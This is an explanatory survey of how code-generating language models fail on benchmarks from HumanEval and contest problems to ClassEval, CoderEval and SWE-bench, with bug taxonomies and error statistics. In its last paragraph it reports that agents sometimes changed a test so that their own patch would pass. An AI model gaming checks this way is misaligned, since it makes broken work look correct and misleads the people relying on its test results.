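Compile-time errors in C# included 409 failed type conversions and 155 functions that did not always return a value. Python accepts such a function and returns None when it reaches no return statement, so the test records a wrong output. The same mistake can therefore count as a compile-time error in C# and as an AssertionError in Python.

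Swift has stricter rules, and Codex broke many of them. It used values that might be missing without checking for them, changed values that Swift treats as constant, and indexed strings with integers, which Swift does not allow. In 113 cases it left out an argument's label. One of these was in an answer to task 83, which is to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Codex wrote `starts_one_ends(n - 1)` where Swift requires `starts_one_ends(n: n - 1)`, so the program did not compile. The compile error hid a functional bug that Python's tests would have exposed, because even with the label the program would return 4 for two-digit numbers instead of 18.

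C# checks types before a program runs and had few type errors, while Racket, which does not, had the most. Strict typing does not explain the whole pattern, though, and Codex's familiarity with each language may matter more. Python is the most widely used of the four and Racket the least, and Codex sometimes answered Racket tasks with text in Markdown, a format for web pages and documentation. Cassano and colleagues suspect that Codex's training data contained little Racket. They also warn that error messages are more specific in some languages than in others, which affects the counts.

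Another of their experiments tested whether compile-time type checks reject code that would have worked. They ran Codex's answers in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, without checking the types first. The pass rate did not change significantly, so most of the answers that the type checker rejected would have failed the tests anyway.

Other translations of HumanEval include HumanEval-X, a manual translation into C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, and Multilingual HumanEval, which *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) describes as an automatic conversion into 12 languages. Cassano and colleagues note that programmers use C++ and Rust for very different work from Python, so a C++ version of HumanEval tests how a model handles the language's syntax and types, but gives it little chance to make the mistakes typical of large C++ systems.

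## Programming-contest problems

A programming-contest problem describes a task in several paragraphs, and a solution must finish within a time limit. In HumanEval and MBPP, a model mostly has to turn a short description into code. In a contest problem, it also has to choose an algorithm, so its answer can fail because the algorithm is wrong or too slow, even if the code implements it correctly.

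*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes the usual format of a programming contest. Contestants get five to ten problems and about three hours to solve them. A server called the judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests. Contestants learn whether their program passed, but not always why it failed.

### The main collections

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, gathered problems from public contest and practice websites. Li and colleagues built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, their code-writing system. Other researchers have collected problems from LeetCode. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, took problems from the website Codeforces and from the contest series that lead to the world finals for university teams (ICPC) and school pupils (IOI).

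| Collection | Problems | Difficulty levels | What the model writes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | Introductory, interview, competition | A function or a whole program | 21 per problem on average (test half) |
| CodeContests | 13,328 for training, 282 for validation and testing | Codeforces ratings | A whole program | About 204 per problem (validation and testing) |
| LeetCode collections | 113 to 2,033 in the studies below | Easy, medium, hard | A function or method with a given first line | LeetCode's hidden tests |
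| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 | Easy, medium, hard, by Codeforces rating | A whole C++ program | Tests of the original contest |

APPS problems come in two formats. "Call-based" problems usually supply a function's first line, and the tests check the returned value, as in HumanEval. "Standard input" problems require a program that reads text and prints its answer. Chen and colleagues note that most of the test problems require whole programs.

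Codeforces shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters. To make up for missing tests, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions produced the same output for it. Most of the tests in CodeContests come from this process.

LiveCodeBench takes problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and uses their release dates to limit contamination. It is separate from LiveCodeBench Pro. It also includes 479 tasks in which a model predicts the output of existing code, so a paper that reports LiveCodeBench scores may not have tested generated code. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* uses these output-prediction tasks.

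Zheng and colleagues excluded LeetCode problems because they consider them easier and more likely to be in training data. They classify difficulty by Codeforces rating, under which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy and those above 3000 as hard. The prompt includes the time and memory limits.

### How contest tasks lead to failures

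The first source of failures is the problem description. APPS problems average 293 words, and contest problems often include a story that has little to do with the task. If a model misses one condition, its program can solve a different problem from the one described.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, using 12 pairs of classic problems. One problem in each pair has a known fast algorithm. The other is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm for it that stays fast as the input grows. A language model rewrote the descriptions, then kept revising them to make a panel of other models fail, with automatic checks that the correct answers stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 29.6 percentage points on the problems with fast algorithms and by 19.5 on the NP-complete ones. Because the rewriting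 was meant to defeat models, these drops are closer to worst cases than to the effect of putting a problem in an ordinary story. Human reviewers found that 20 of 480 sampled descriptions had changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20, but the descriptions nobody reviewed probably contain more.

Strict formats cause a different kind of failure. If an input line contains "5 3" and a Python program reads it as a single integer, the program crashes before it reaches the algorithm. Returning a value in the wrong format can also cause a crash. In *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023) print a ChatGPT function that should have calculated a mean of 2.375 but returned 2, and LeetCode reported a TypeError. They blame integer division, which rounded the result down. But according to the error message, 2 is not a valid list of numbers, and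 the template in the prompt specified a list, so the function would still have crashed with the division corrected.

Time limits turn a slow algorithm into a failure. One APPS problem asks how many substrings of a string of digits are even numbers. For "1234" the answer is 6: the substrings 2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234. The following program, a simplified version of an answer by GPT-2, tries every start and end:

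```python
n = int(input())
s = input()
count = 0
for start in range(n):
    for end in range(start, n):
        if int(s[end]) % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
print(count)
```

The program is correct, since a number is even exactly when its last digit is. But it checks n(n+1)/2 substrings for an input of n digits, so ten times as many digits take about a hundred times as long. If Python manages ten million steps per second, 1,000 digits take about a twentieth of a second (500,000 steps) and 100,000 digits take more than eight minutes (five billion steps). The program would start to fail at around 6,300 digits under a two-second limit, which is what Codeforces allows for a sample problem in the AlphaCode paper.

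A faster program goes through the string once. An even digit in position i, counting from 1, is the last digit of i substrings, so the program only has to add up the positions of the even digits. For "1234" this gives 2 + 4 = 6. For 100,000 digits it takes about a hundredth of a second.

The slow program therefore fails only if the tests include a long enough string. A test that Codeforces shows in full has at most about 400 characters, for which the slow program needs about 80,000 steps. GPT-2's original answer passed all 18 tests in APPS. It converts each whole substring to an integer, and recent versions of Python by default raise an error when converting strings of more than 4,300 digits, so on a very long input it would now crash before the time ran out. So the same answer could count as correct, too slow or a runtime error, depending on the tests and the version of Python.

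Li and colleagues checked by hand how often tests accept wrong or slow programs. For each dataset, they chose 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and examined one accepted answer to each. In APPS, 60% of these answers were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow. In CodeContests, 4% were wrong and another 42% were correct but too slow. They had sampled between 10,000 and a million answers per problem, which gives wrong programs many chances to pass, so the rates may be lower in studies that sample once. Still, a bug study that relied on the CodeContests tests would probably miss many slow algorithms.

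### Bugs in answers to LeetCode problems

In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested Codex on 60 easy and 53 medium problems from LeetCode contests held after its training data ended. They left example inputs and outputs out of the prompt. Codex wrote 50 Java answers per problem, and the researchers submitted the five it rated most likely to be correct. All five failed on 67 problems, which gave 335 wrong answers. Two researchers repaired each answer with the smallest change that LeetCode accepted, and classified the bug by that change.

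The researchers attributed 57% of the failures to a wrong algorithm, 19% to bugs in several places, 13% to a bug in one place and 11% to syntax errors such as incomplete code. Wrong algorithms accounted for 30% of the failures on easy problems and 69% on medium ones. In one case, Codex used dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from smaller subproblems, where it did not apply. The researchers suspect that the function's name, `minimumOperations`, led to this mistake, because programs for other tasks use the same name.

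Fan and colleagues excluded every problem that Codex solved at least once. This probably increased the share of wrong algorithms, because it removed failures in which Codex could produce a suitable algorithm but made a slip. They also counted answers that exceeded the time limit as wrong algorithms, so their results do not show how many of these algorithms were merely too slow.

Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues counted slow programs separately. They asked the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to solve each of 2,033 LeetCode problems once in Python and once in Java, and 1,310 of the 4,066 programs failed. The shares below are calculated from their counts for both languages.

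| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that failed | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| *Of these:* wrong output | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| Compile or runtime error | 12% | 11% | 18% |
| Too slow | 2% | 5% | 2% |

The most common crash in Java was an invalid index, with 45 cases. In Python, type mismatches (27 cases) were slightly more common than invalid indices (25).

Slow programs made up no larger a share of the failures on hard problems than on easy ones, probably because LeetCode stops at the first failed test. If a program gives a wrong output on a small input, LeetCode doesn't check whether it is also too slow on a large one.

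Another study of ChatGPT supports this explanation. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 728 LeetCode problems in five languages. On the 354 problems published after 2021, which were newer than the model's training data, LeetCode accepted about 20% of the programs. Programs that ran out of time tended to fail later in the test suite, having passed 51% of the tests on average, compared with 25% for programs with wrong answers. The types of failure also varied by language. On these newer problems, 24% of the C programs did not compile, compared with 9% of the Java programs. About 9% of the Python programs ran out of time, compared with 4% of those in C, which usually runs faster.

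Liu, Tang and colleagues classified the bugs in 157 wrong answers to 50 problems, using nearly the same categories as Fan and colleagues' Codex study. They found a wrong algorithm in 39% of the answers and bugs that needed large repairs in several places in 32%. Excluding syntax errors, the corresponding shares in the Codex study are 64% and 5%. The combined shares are close, at 72% and 69%. A program with the wrong algorithm also needs a large repair, so much of the difference may come from how each team distinguished the two categories.

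### Expert diagnosis and newer models

Zheng and colleagues had experts in contest programming examine 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. For each submission, the experts recorded the judge's verdict, decided whether the error was in the idea or the implementation, and noted whether the program failed the examples in the problem statement.

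The o3-mini submissions had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the human submissions, and 25 fewer in its implementation. Only human submissions had errors in input or output format, but 45 more of o3-mini's programs failed the examples given with the problems. Unlike o3-mini, the humans could run their programs before submitting them, so part of the difference in algorithm errors may come from humans discarding bad ideas after a quick test.

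In interactive problems, the program exchanges messages with the judge. If the exchange stalls, the judge gives the verdict "idleness limit exceeded", a failure that cannot occur in other tasks. Most of o3-mini's submissions to interactive problems received this verdict.

Wrong answers are still the most common type of failure in two 2026 studies of contest problems. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports wrong answers in 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of a Claude model's 115. Only one of these 314 failures was a timeout. The models may have used fast algorithms, but tests without large inputs would also produce few timeouts.

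Another 31 of the Claude model's failures were compile errors, which the paper links to formatting problems in long written reasoning. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) also found many compile errors, particularly for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same with o4-mini-high and suggest that the model had learned during training to rely on a compiler, which it did not have in their evaluation. Compile errors in such studies may therefore reflect the set-up more than the model's knowledge of the language.

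In the study by Sayeedi and colleagues, by contrast, runtime errors were the largest group of failures on NP-complete problems, at 44%, and nearly half of these errors came from malformed or cut-off code. These shares mostly reflect weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68% of the NP-complete problems, compared with 35% for the average model, so it contributed only about 4% of the failures.

Sayeedi and colleagues also gave programs ten times as long to run, which raised accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. They conclude that time was not the main obstacle. The small gain is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the running time of an exhaustive search can double with each item added to the input, in which case ten times as long would allow only about three more items.

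### Contest code and everyday software

Unlike most programming work, contest problems state exact limits for their inputs, need no existing code, and produce programs that nobody has to maintain. Everyday software rarely requires a new algorithm, so the share of wrong algorithms on LeetCode is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere. Recent contests may be even less typical. Zheng and colleagues found that three models' ratings fell sharply in the latest contests, and suggested that organisers may now choose problems that exploit models' weaknesses to make cheating harder.

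This isolation, which HumanEval and MBPP share, is also an advantage, because failures depend more on a model's reasoning. *Idea First, Code Later* tested this by giving models a correct explanation of how to solve each problem. Most models then failed noticeably less often, so many of their failures had come from lacking a suitable method. But many programs still gave wrong answers or did not compile, so researchers studying reasoning errors have to separate them from coding errors.

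Another argument for contest problems is that some come with demanding tests. LiveCodeBench Pro uses the original judges. On Codeforces, expert testers try to get faulty programs past the tests before a contest, and participants can later submit inputs that break accepted programs. The tests in APPS are much less demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 answers that had passed problems with only two tests and found that 8 (two-thirds) were wrong. They report this as an error rate below 1% because they divided by nearly all the two-test problems, including those the model had failed.

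## Library calls, classes and functions from real projects

*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2023) analysed the 100 most popular Java and 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. More than 70% of the functions needed something beyond the language and its standard library, such as a third-party package or code elsewhere in the same project. HumanEval, MBPP and contest problems contain almost no such functions. Other benchmarks cover library calls, whole classes and functions taken from real projects, and each of these makes new mistakes possible.

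### Library calls

DS-1000 (2022) has 1,000 short Python tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Yu and colleagues note that it covers only seven libraries, all for data science. BigCodeBench is broader, with 1,140 tasks covering 139 libraries.

A model has to write each library call from memory unless the prompt includes the library's documentation. It may import a package that does not exist, which causes a ModuleNotFoundError in Python. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) also lists calls to functions that a library does not have, which cause AttributeErrors or ImportErrors, and invented parameters, which cause TypeErrors.

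Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, give an example of an invented parameter. The task was to turn text such as "3 weeks" into a `timedelta`, Python's object for a length of time. For a year, the model CodeGen wrote:

```python
datetime.timedelta(year=1)
```

`timedelta` accepts weeks, days and smaller units but has no `year` parameter, so this line raises a TypeError. (The reference solution counts a year as 365 days.) CodeGen's program reaches the line only if the input is exactly "year", so a test suite without that input would miss the mistake.

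Libraries also change. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, found answers that called `getchildren()`, an XML-reading function that works only in some versions of Python. Other answers to the same task used the newer alternative, so outdated training data cannot fully explain the calls to `getchildren()`.

BigCodeBench supplied 3,925 of the 6,066 hard-to-detect faults in the testing study by Hamidi and colleagues, mostly because it has the most tasks. Each of their five models wrote 20 answers per task. Their counts imply that a model produced at least one such fault on 69% of BigCodeBench tasks, 63% of HumanEval tasks and 31% of MBPP tasks. Models were therefore only slightly more likely to produce a hard-to-detect fault on library tasks than on HumanEval tasks. But half of the prompts contained deliberate defects, such as missing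 information, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

### Classes with shared state

A class groups functions, called methods, that share data stored in fields. Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote the 100 Python classes in *ClassEval* by hand, which took about 500 person-hours. The model receives a skeleton of each class with the constructor, which sets up the fields, and the first line and description of every other method. About 66% of the 412 methods use a field, and 26% call another method of the same class.

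One class in ClassEval simulates a vending machine. In one test, the machine holds ten Cokes, and the method `purchase_item` must return the remaining balance and reduce the stock to nine. A method that returned the right balance but left the stock at ten would pass a HumanEval-style test that checks only the return value, but ClassEval's tests also check the object's fields. Another test calls several methods and requires a stock of 19 after a purchase and a delivery of ten. If that test fails, the bug could be in any of the methods called up to that point.

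A model can also misread the structure of a field. In this shortened example, the constructor stores the healthy range of the body mass index for men and women, and GPT-3.5 wrote the last line:

```python
self.BMI_std = [
    {"male": [20, 25]},
    {"female": [19, 24]}
]

bmi_std = self.BMI_std[0][self.sex]
```

The first item in the list contains only the range for men, so the lookup raises a KeyError when `self.sex` is "female".

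Du and colleagues tested 11 models. GPT-4 solved 85.4% of HumanEval but 62.5% of ClassEval's methods and 37.0% of its complete classes. All the models used fields more reliably than they called other methods. On average, the models correctly wrote about 28% of the methods that needed to call one or two others.

The researchers then used the error logs to sort the errors by type. AttributeErrors made up 52% and TypeErrors 32%. About 5% were errors from the database system SQLite and about 2% were permission errors. The last two types can occur in ClassEval because seven of its tasks use databases and nine handle files.

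The breakdown contains no AssertionErrors, although some methods in the 11 models' answers must have returned wrong values. It therefore probably covers only crashes, and the percentages do not show how common these errors are among all failures. Some of the 52% may come from unfinished classes, because a test that calls a method the model never wrote would also raise an AttributeError.

ClassEval also leaves out much of what makes real classes difficult. Du and colleagues excluded network programming, graphical interfaces, data visualisation, system programming and concurrency (running several parts of a program at the same time). They also avoided operations that are hard to test, such as closing a database connection. Studies that use ClassEval will therefore miss connections left open and processes overwriting each other's data, even if models make these mistakes often.

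Results also depend on how the model is asked to write the class. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once, while the other models did better one method at a time. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) found that methods written separately can each look plausible but use names or shared data inconsistently. The study also repaired faults in ClassEval. Results generally improved afterwards, so the benchmark probably caused some of the earlier failures.

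Newer benchmarks continue this approach. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5.1 on class tasks designed to be harder. RealClassEval, from *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), uses classes from real projects.

### Functions that depend on a project

CoderEval contains 230 Python functions from 43 open-source projects and 230 Java functions from 10. The evaluation program replaces the original function with the generated one in a copy of the project, then runs the tests for that function.

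Yu and colleagues sort the functions into six levels according to the most distant code each one depends on. The table shows the Python tasks, and the number of tasks at each level is calculated from the published pass rates. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5.

| Furthest code the function needs | Tasks | ChatGPT's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in features of Python | 35 | 52% |
| Standard library | 28 | 15% |
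| Public packages | 21 | 21% |
| Same class | 55 | 9% |
| Same file | 68 | 21% |
| Other files in the project | 23 | 10% |

The pass rate does not fall steadily with each level, so the tasks must also differ in difficulty for other reasons. CoderEval also leaves out the functions that depend most on their projects, those with ten or more references to outside code, because the researchers expected every model to fail on them.

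The new kind of mistake at this level is a wrong guess about the project. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the answer had to call `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, which the project defines elsewhere. The model PanGu-α instead called `generate_default_schema()`, which is a reasonable name, but the function does not exist.

The model had little chance of finding the right name, because the prompt contained only the function's first line and docstring. CoderEval lists the outside names that each function uses and everything available in the function's file, but Yu and colleagues left both lists out of their prompts. They give this omission as the reason ChatGPT did worse on CoderEval than on HumanEval. Some researchers still use such prompts with newer models. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), for example, used them to test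 reasoning models on CoderEval.

### Ten bug patterns in CoderEval answers

Tambon and colleagues used CoderEval for one of the most detailed classifications of bugs in generated code. They took answers from CoderEval's published data instead of generating new ones. The data included ten Python answers per task from each of three models: CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex.

First they removed every task that needs code from the same class, file or project. They argued that the docstrings of such tasks often lack necessary information, so even a programmer who had not seen the original function would struggle to write it. A bug in a model's answer to such a task would not necessarily show a weakness of the model.

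By the counts in the table above, this removed 146 of the 230 tasks. The remaining 84 had 2,520 answers, of which CoderEval's tests had flagged 1,997 as buggy. The study therefore covers only functions from real projects that could run outside those projects. The filter excluded most mistakes with a class's fields or a project's own functions, so the study can't be used to estimate how often models make them.

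The researchers labelled a random sample of 333 buggy answers, developing the categories as they went. Two of them worked independently and agreed on 258 answers before discussion, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 108 person-hours.

| Pattern | What is wrong with the code | All three models | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | It solves a different problem from the one described | 20.77% | 15.03% |
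| Missing corner case | It works except in certain special cases | 15.27% | 23.53% |
| Silly mistake | It contains oddities such as identical "if" and "else" branches | 9.57% | 7.84% |
| Hallucinated object | It uses something that does not exist, such as an undefined function | 9.57% | 10.46% |
| Incomplete generation | It is empty or breaks off | 9.57% | 9.80% |
| Wrong attribute | It uses an incorrect or non-existent attribute of an object or module | 8.55% | 8.50% |
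| Non-prompted consideration | It adds a step that nobody asked for | 8.15% | 11.76% |
| Prompt-biased code | It relies too heavily on examples or words in the prompt | 6.52% | 7.19% |
| Syntax error | It breaks the rules of Python | 6.11% | 3.27% |
| Wrong input type | It passes the wrong type of value to a function | 5.91% | 2.61% |

Codex wrote a function that should handle polygons with any number of corners but works only for four, the number in the prompt's example. In another answer, it sorted a list that the prompt only asked it to return, so the output was in the wrong order.

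The percentages are shares of labels, although the paper describes them as shares of code samples. The ten figures add up to 100%, even though about 38% of the answers received more than one label. Of the roughly 490 labels, 102 were for misinterpretation, which therefore affected about 31% of the answers.

All three models have long been superseded. The versions of CodeGen and PanGu-Coder that Yu and colleagues describe had only about 300 million parameters each, which is small by today's standards. CodeGen accounts for most of the silly mistakes and syntax errors. Codex, the strongest of the three, had more missing corner cases and unrequested steps. Its column is probably the best guide to newer models, although Codex dates from 2021.

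To check whether the bug patterns occur in practice, Tambon and colleagues surveyed people who work with language models. They emailed 382 people, posted the survey on Reddit and received 34 responses, 25 of them from students and academics. Respondents had encountered all ten patterns. They reported wrong attributes, prompt-biased code and missing corner cases most often, and syntax errors and silly mistakes least often. They considered missing corner cases the hardest to diagnose and misinterpretations the hardest to fix.

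The researchers conclude that the frequencies survey respondents reported are similar to those in the Codex sample. The correlation was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen. With only ten categories, a correlation of 0.47 could easily be due to chance. The survey is better evidence that the patterns exist outside CoderEval than that their frequencies in the sample are typical.

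### Invented names: the model or the missing context?

Hallucinated objects and wrong attributes together make up 18% of the labels in the study by Tambon and colleagues. Missing project code cannot explain these mistakes, because the reference solutions did not need any. Asked to turn file paths into search patterns, Codex wrote a single line that called the nonexistent function `find_path_to_glob` for each path. According to the researchers, models that struggle with a task sometimes call an undefined function that would do the main work and name it after words in the prompt.

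But the filter did not remove every prompt that lacked information. One docstring, garbled by a line break, seemed to describe converting text into bytes, while the reference solution did the reverse. The researchers attributed up to 72% of the bugs in this task to missing corner cases. In another task, the docstring described only a check for whether a host was "the localhost", meaning the computer the program runs on. Codex's code checked three standard names and addresses. The reference solution also looked up the computer's own network name, so Codex's answer was also counted as missing a corner case, although a programmer could have made the same choice.

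Zhang and colleagues used all 230 Python tasks. They had six models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, write ten answers to each, then classified the hallucinations, a term they use broadly enough to include many ordinary bugs. About 44% of the hallucinations conflicted with the requirements of the task, 32% with public knowledge such as how a library works, and 25% with the project. The last group includes undefined or unimported names (11%) and wrong assumptions about files, settings and other resources (12%).

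Whether an error concerns public knowledge or the project does not reliably show whether the model or the prompt caused it. Some project errors occurred even though the model had the information it needed. One answer looked for a file in an "archive" folder that did not exist, although the function receives the correct location as an argument. Conversely, some conflicts with the requirements may come from docstrings that left a requirement out.

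The researchers also tested whether more context helps by adding ten pieces of code from the same project to each prompt. They chose code that shared words with the task description. Pass@1 rose for all six models, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 10.4% to 12.6%, a gain of about five tasks.

Missing context may still matter despite this small gain, because code that shares words with a description may not contain the definition that the function needs. The set-up also seems to have had a larger effect than the added code. Yu and colleagues' results by level give GPT-3.5 an overall pass@1 of about 21% on the same tasks, without any project code in the prompt.

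*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found the same problem in models that repair faulty functions. Many of the non-existent names appeared where the repair relied on a new helper or variable outside the functions in the prompt. In one case, the developers had fixed the bug by adding a variable called `removeGlobals` to the project. Showing the model the whole project would not have supplied this name, because the variable did not exist before the fix. The model would have had to define it outside the code it was repairing.

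*XREPOTEST* (2026) had models write tests for existing projects in several languages, with and without extra context, and sorted their invented library calls by type. In Go, context reduced the share involving invented packages from 23.2% to 3.9%, while the share calling non-existent functions in real packages rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. These are shares of all invented calls, so the second could rise even if the number of such calls stayed the same. Still, the figures suggest that context helps more with choosing a real package than with choosing a function that exists in it.

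*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that when models were asked which of a project's functions a new function would need, they sometimes listed functions that do not exist. The researchers' system therefore searches the project for each function the model lists.

None of these studies measures how many invented names would disappear if the model had all the information it needed. CoderEval's lists of the names each function uses would make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could give the same models the same tasks with and without the lists and label the failures both times. Any invented names that remained with the lists would be much harder to attribute to missing information in the prompt.

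## Fixing issues in whole repositories

SWE-bench gives a model a project's entire code and a description of a problem. The model has to find the code to change, whereas CoderEval specifies which function to write. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Researchers who study failures on SWE-bench therefore examine wrong patches, and a patch can be wrong because of code that the model never opened.

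### How an issue becomes a task

GitHub users open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. Developers propose changes through pull requests, which a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. A change to the test files probably means that the developer added a test for the fix.

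For each remaining pull request, the researchers went back to the saved version of the code from just before the change. They added the pull request's tests and ran them, then added the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. A task needed at least one test that failed the first time and passed the second. After they dropped the cases that did not install or run properly, 2,294 tasks remained.

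Each task has two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests show whether a patch solves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which succeed both before and after the developers' fix, show whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

The model receives the issue and the code at the starting commit, but not the tests. The issue averages 195 words, and the code averages 438,000 lines. The developers' patch, which serves as the reference solution, changes 33 lines on average.

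One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, which was converting 16-bit floating-point numbers to 64-bit ones when it should have left them alone. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, describe a failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between its patch and the developers' patch comes down to one condition, simplified here:

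```python
if kind not in "fc":  # Claude: convert all but real and complex floats
if kind in "iu":      # developers: convert only integers
```

Both conditions leave 16-bit floats unchanged, so both solve the issue. But Claude's condition also converts true/false values (kind "b") to floats. This broke tests that had passed before, so the attempt failed.

The first models tested on SWE-bench could not explore the code. Jimenez and colleagues gave them files selected by a keyword search. At one of the size limits they tried, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 solved about 2% of the tasks, and more than half of its patches could not be applied to the code. Later studies mostly use agents, which can search the repository themselves.

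### Verified, Pro and newer versions

Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three experts checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). According to the benchmark's own estimates, an experienced engineer could finish 91% of these within an hour after getting to know the code. Almost half (231) come from one project, the web framework Django.

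Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the Verified tasks need only one or two lines changed. Their own benchmark leaves out the smallest changes, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Some of the tasks come from private code that they bought from start-ups.

Deng and colleagues also had people rewrite each task description and add a list of requirements. The description gives the names of any new functions or classes that the tests call. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or interfaces. But the additions probably also prevent some misunderstandings that an ordinary issue would cause, so a study of failures on Pro may find fewer of them.

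The table compares these benchmarks with some of the newer ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | Python | Merged pull requests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | Python | Checked subset of SWE-bench |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 | Several, including Python and Go | Project histories, with rewritten descriptions |
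| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 | 9 | Manually checked tasks |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 | Pull requests, collected automatically |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | 5 | Newly written |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 87 | 11 | Newly written |

Several of these benchmarks are meant to limit contamination. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes SWE-bench Live, which keeps adding new issues. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) automates the whole process of building tasks, without manual checks, which makes its size possible but leaves more room for faulty tasks. DeepSWE avoids published fixes altogether. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), its developers wrote new tasks and reference solutions and did not merge the solutions into the original projects.

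### What goes wrong in failed attempts

Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 random tasks from Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. The researchers compared each failed patch with the developers' patch, read the agent's log where necessary, and gave the attempt one label for its earliest decisive mistake.

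| Stage | Example | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Following a wrong suggestion in the issue | 71 | 29% |
| Finding the code | Missing a file that also needs changing | 17 | 7% |
| Planning and writing the fix | Solving only part of the problem | 90 | 37% |
| Carrying out the edit | Assuming that a failed edit worked | 4 | 2% |
| Passing the tests | Breaking existing behaviour | 61 | 25% |

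In 40 of the 61 failures in the last row, the researchers considered the patch correct and attributed the failure to the tests. The other 21 include the Astropy patch above and patches that ran code at the wrong moment.

In one Django task, models had to add a new parameter to every kind of database constraint. They added it to the main class and the related classes nearby, but missed one in a separate folder for PostgreSQL. As a result, their patches worked with Django's default database but failed with PostgreSQL.

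In another Astropy task, Claude found the right file but wrote only half of the fix. Its patch let users save tables with extra header rows but did not change the code that reads tables. When a user loaded one of these tables, the program tried to read the extra headers as numbers and crashed.

A failed edit can also make a model abandon a correct fix. GPT-5 had found the cause of a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and tried to insert a line that sorted some values. Its edit command matched nothing in the file, so the code didn't change, but the command still reported success. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 concluded that the fix was wrong and switched to a worse one.

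The 243 failures come from far fewer tasks. Gemini failed 24 tasks in all three runs, and these account for 72 of its 82 failures. Jiang and colleagues also found that misleading hints or old comments in the code caused exactly nine failures for each model, which they interpret as a weakness the models share. Three tasks that every model failed in all three runs would also produce nine failures per model.

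Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, studied existing logs from three systems that had attempted all of Verified with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Anthropic's Tools + Claude are agents, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps to find and repair the code. The researchers sampled 150 issues that at least one system had failed to solve and identified 342 failures in 25 categories. An issue could receive several labels.

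Agentless made an error in finding the code in 51% of the issues it failed to fix. About half of the two agents' failures (49% and 52%) involved an error in the cycle of testing and revising a patch. An agent might make nearly the same edit repeatedly, change a test so that its patch would pass, or misread the test output and submit a broken patch too early. Agentless has no such cycle, so it cannot make these errors. For OpenHands, the share of failures involving these errors rose from 27% on the easiest issues to 64% on the hardest, although the sample contained only 20 hard issues.

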